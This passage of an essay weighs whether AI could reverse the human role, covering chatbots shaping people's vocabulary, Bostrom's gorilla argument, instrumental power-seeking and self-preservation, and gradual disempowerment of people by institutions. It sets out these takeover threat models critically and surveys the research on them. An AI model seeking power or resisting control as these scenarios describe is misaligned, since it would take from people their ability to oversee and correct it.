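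Winner was thinking mainly of large technical systems, such as power networks and defence industries. He argued that such systems tend to control the markets they depend on, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, and promote the needs they serve. For example, a power company that has built too many generators may start persuading people to heat their homes with electricity. Nobody has to intend the reversal, because each step looks like a sensible use of existing equipment.

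Berry (2022), in *AI is turning us into machines*, saw something similar in voice assistants. People who talked to Siri or Alexa learned to use short, literal commands and stopped asking questions like whether the prime minister is a moral person. He feared that they would come to speak to one another in the same narrow way. This example is now dated because the machines have adapted to people, who can ramble, joke or change the subject with a chatbot and usually be understood. His other example, people clicking "like" instead of saying something to a friend, has dated less.

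Chatbots that talk well may influence speech more than ones that talk badly. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since updated with recordings up to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for words that ChatGPT overuses, above all "delve". They transcribed podcasts because such a word in writing may only show that someone pasted in a chatbot's text. They then used a classifier to keep only the unscripted episodes, which left 824,634.

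To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, researchers combined data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, people on science and technology podcasts said "delve" about 44% more often than this estimate. The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13 of them.

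Use of "delve" then fell, and by early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. Newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it much less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which were mocked less, stayed high.

An experiment with 496 people suggests that people can pick up words from interacting with a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to say, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

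This is good evidence that people adjust to machines without noticing, but it isn't reverse adaptation. People pick up words about equally from anyone they talk to, and someone who says "delve" still wants to say the same things. The fall of "delve" even shows that people pushed back once they knew about the influence. Yakura and colleagues worry more that, because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, everyone's language could become more alike, and perhaps their ideas too. That would matter for adaptability, since culture seems to improve fastest when groups are partly separate and don't all copy the same design.

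Another experiment comes closer to changing what people value. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a Washington University study in which people played a bargaining game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People who believed their choices would train an AI refused unfair offers more often, at their own expense, and kept doing so after the training ended. The AI's presence changed their behavior, but they were also trying to shape the AI by teaching it fairness. Showing reverse adaptation in Winner's sense would require evidence that people or institutions have dropped an aim because machines serve it badly, and none of these studies looked for that.

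### The gorilla comparison

So far the machines have only influenced people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a larger reversal in mind. In a 2015 radio interview, which Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, quotes, Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and gave the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. His argument has three premises:

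- Humans dominate gorillas because they are more intelligent, since gorillas are far stronger.
- People could build machines that are more intelligent than humans.
- Whatever gave humans power over gorillas would also give such machines power over humans.

The human future would then depend on what the machines did, and they could harm people without being hostile. Gorillas lose their forests mostly to people who want land, timber or minerals and have nothing against gorillas. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them, but their survival still depends on what people do.

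Brock, an essayist, objects that the comparison depicts people as helpless without explaining how they would become so. Showing that machines would have power over people requires saying what the machines could do and how that would overcome people who resisted. Calling machines "smarter" skips these steps, because a system can be better at many tasks without being able to pursue a future of its own choosing.

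Brock is right about the gap, and Bostrom has tried to fill part of it in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so a machine that was very good at finding means to ends would have reason to seek them. But a machine could have reason to seek power and still be unable to get it, like the brilliant prisoner in a bare cell. Brock also stresses that good performance doesn't establish that a machine experiences anything or has interests. That matters less here, since a chess program can beat people without wanting to win.

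The first premise is weaker than it looks. Humans have had brains of roughly the modern size for a few hundred thousand years, but for nearly all of that time gorillas had little to fear from them. Humans became a threat as they accumulated knowledge and worked together in larger numbers. Individual intelligence was not enough to keep Franklin's officers alive on King William Island.

Machines don't need 300,000 years to build up a culture, because developers train them on much of what people have already written down. They can also run in many copies and leave notes for one another, as one model did when it wrote game manuals for another. But people control the chips, power stations and factories that machines depend on, and gorillas never had anything comparable to withhold from humans. Whether AI could reverse the human role therefore depends on whether people would give that control away.

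### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI might reverse the human role gradually, without any machine plotting against people. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly serve human wants, however imperfectly. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do their work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. For example, a king who starved his farmers and soldiers would soon have no food and no army.

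Consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output in the United States, and about 60% of output has gone to wages for a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and human wants have less influence on what companies make. A firm that requires people to check every decision will also lose out to a faster one that doesn't.

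A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would likewise have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. These changes would reinforce each other. Voters might push for laws to protect their jobs, but the companies that gained from replacing them would have more money to spend on changing the law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people receive 80 of it, and later it produces 1,000 and people receive 120. People are 50% richer, but they are relatively disempowered because their share has dropped from 80% to 12%, which leaves them far less influence over what the economy makes. If AI-run companies then outbid people for land and electricity, people may no longer be able to buy or heat a house with their 120, and their disempowerment becomes absolute. In the worst case,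 they couldn't keep themselves alive.

Companies have owners, so the missing 880 would presumably belong to somebody. But Kulveit and colleagues think the owners might have no useful control if AI's decisions were too fast, numerous and complicated for them to check.

History offers only a partial test of the claim about states, because every state so far has needed many of its people. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their people have often been less answerable to them, which fits the claim. Norway is a well-known exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Pensioners also complicate the claim, since they do little paid work but governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Perhaps institutions that are already strong can survive when the state no longer needs people's labour. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on their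 children's work, and even oil states need human soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements, pass laws and sometimes fight, he argues, and any of these could slow a technology or redirect it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

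Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that noticing may not be enough when people are losing their means of resistance, such as money, votes and public debate. The word "delve" is a small example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind, since people noticed a machine's influence and reversed it. But dropping a word puts no one at a disadvantage, while a company that drops AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear that without AI its army would lose to one that uses it.

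Jedlička's objection counts strongly against the idea that people will drift quietly into irrelevance, but it gives less reason to expect that things will go well. He doesn't use it to argue that they will, and he thinks the worst disruption could come from conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

### A new kind of library

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue against thinking of large models as actors that could take over a role, as the discussion so far has done. They compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what many other people know. A price, for instance, sums up the wants and costs of thousands of strangers in one number, and a language model does something similar with the text it learned from.

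On this view, AI should make people more adaptable, because human adaptability has always depended on learning from others. Amundsen had to travel to the Arctic to learn from the Netsilik. A student who wants to understand gene editing can now question an AI trained on most of what people have published about it, and Contractor and Reyes found that students who do this learn. The fear that machines will replace human adaptability would then be misplaced, because AI, like a library, would be something people learn from.

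The comparison to books is more apt for a model that answers questions than for one that acts. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models worked out how unfamiliar games work by pressing the keys, which a book can't do, and they needed fewer moves than people did. If these models count as a cultural technology because they learned from human records, then so does an educated person.

AI could still do harm under this label, as Farrell and his co-authors recognize. They note that earlier technologies of this kind created winners and losers, and that societies had to invent ways of keeping them in check. Their examples include markets and bureaucracies, the kind of systems that Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop serving people once they no longer depend on them. A bureaucracy can harm people even though it has no mind of its own. The two groups disagree more about what a model is than about whether people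 could lose control of its effects on their institutions.

### Which capacity would have to change hands

How worrying the reversal looks depends partly on one's account of intelligence, because machines would need a different ability under each account.

| Account of intelligence | What would have to pass to machines | Whether they have it now |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Coping with the unforeseen by learning from experience | Within a task, yes; from one task to the next, mostly through written notes |
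| Achieving goals | Getting results in many kinds of situation | Over a wide range of work on computers, much less in the physical world |
| Efficient learning | Picking up new skills from little practice | In small games with fixed rules, yes; less clear in most jobs |
| Changing the environment | Remaking the surroundings to suit some purpose | Mostly through people, who own the equipment |

The goal definition suits the gorilla comparison best, since power over people would help with many goals. But the comparison leaves out resources such as money, factories and the legal right to sign contracts, which aren't part of an agent's intelligence. A machine could have all the intelligence it needed and still depend on someone to give it these resources.

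Chollet's definition may be the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, although it mentions neither power nor aims. When looms and calculators took over human tasks, people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. People can keep doing this only if they learn new work sooner or more cheaply than machines can. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that they can't count on that advantage, though a job with unclear aims and difficult colleagues is a much harder test than a game.

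Under Wang's definition, people keep an important role for now, because when the world changes, someone has to notice that a model with frozen weights is out of date and retrain it or correct its notes. Better continual learning would shrink that role. It would make the machines more useful and remove one reason for institutions to keep people involved.

Changing the environment, by contrast, takes no intelligence. Microbes did it when they filled the air with oxygen. Cars have no goals and learn nothing, yet within a lifetime people had rebuilt their cities around them and were teaching small children to keep out of the road. So even if LeCun and Chen are right that AI isn't really intelligent, people could still end up living in surroundings shaped for machines. With cars, people could at least reverse the process. In the 1970s Dutch residents protested about the number of children dying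 on the roads, and their cities began to take streets back for bicycles. The protesters had influence because councils needed their votes and shops needed their custom.
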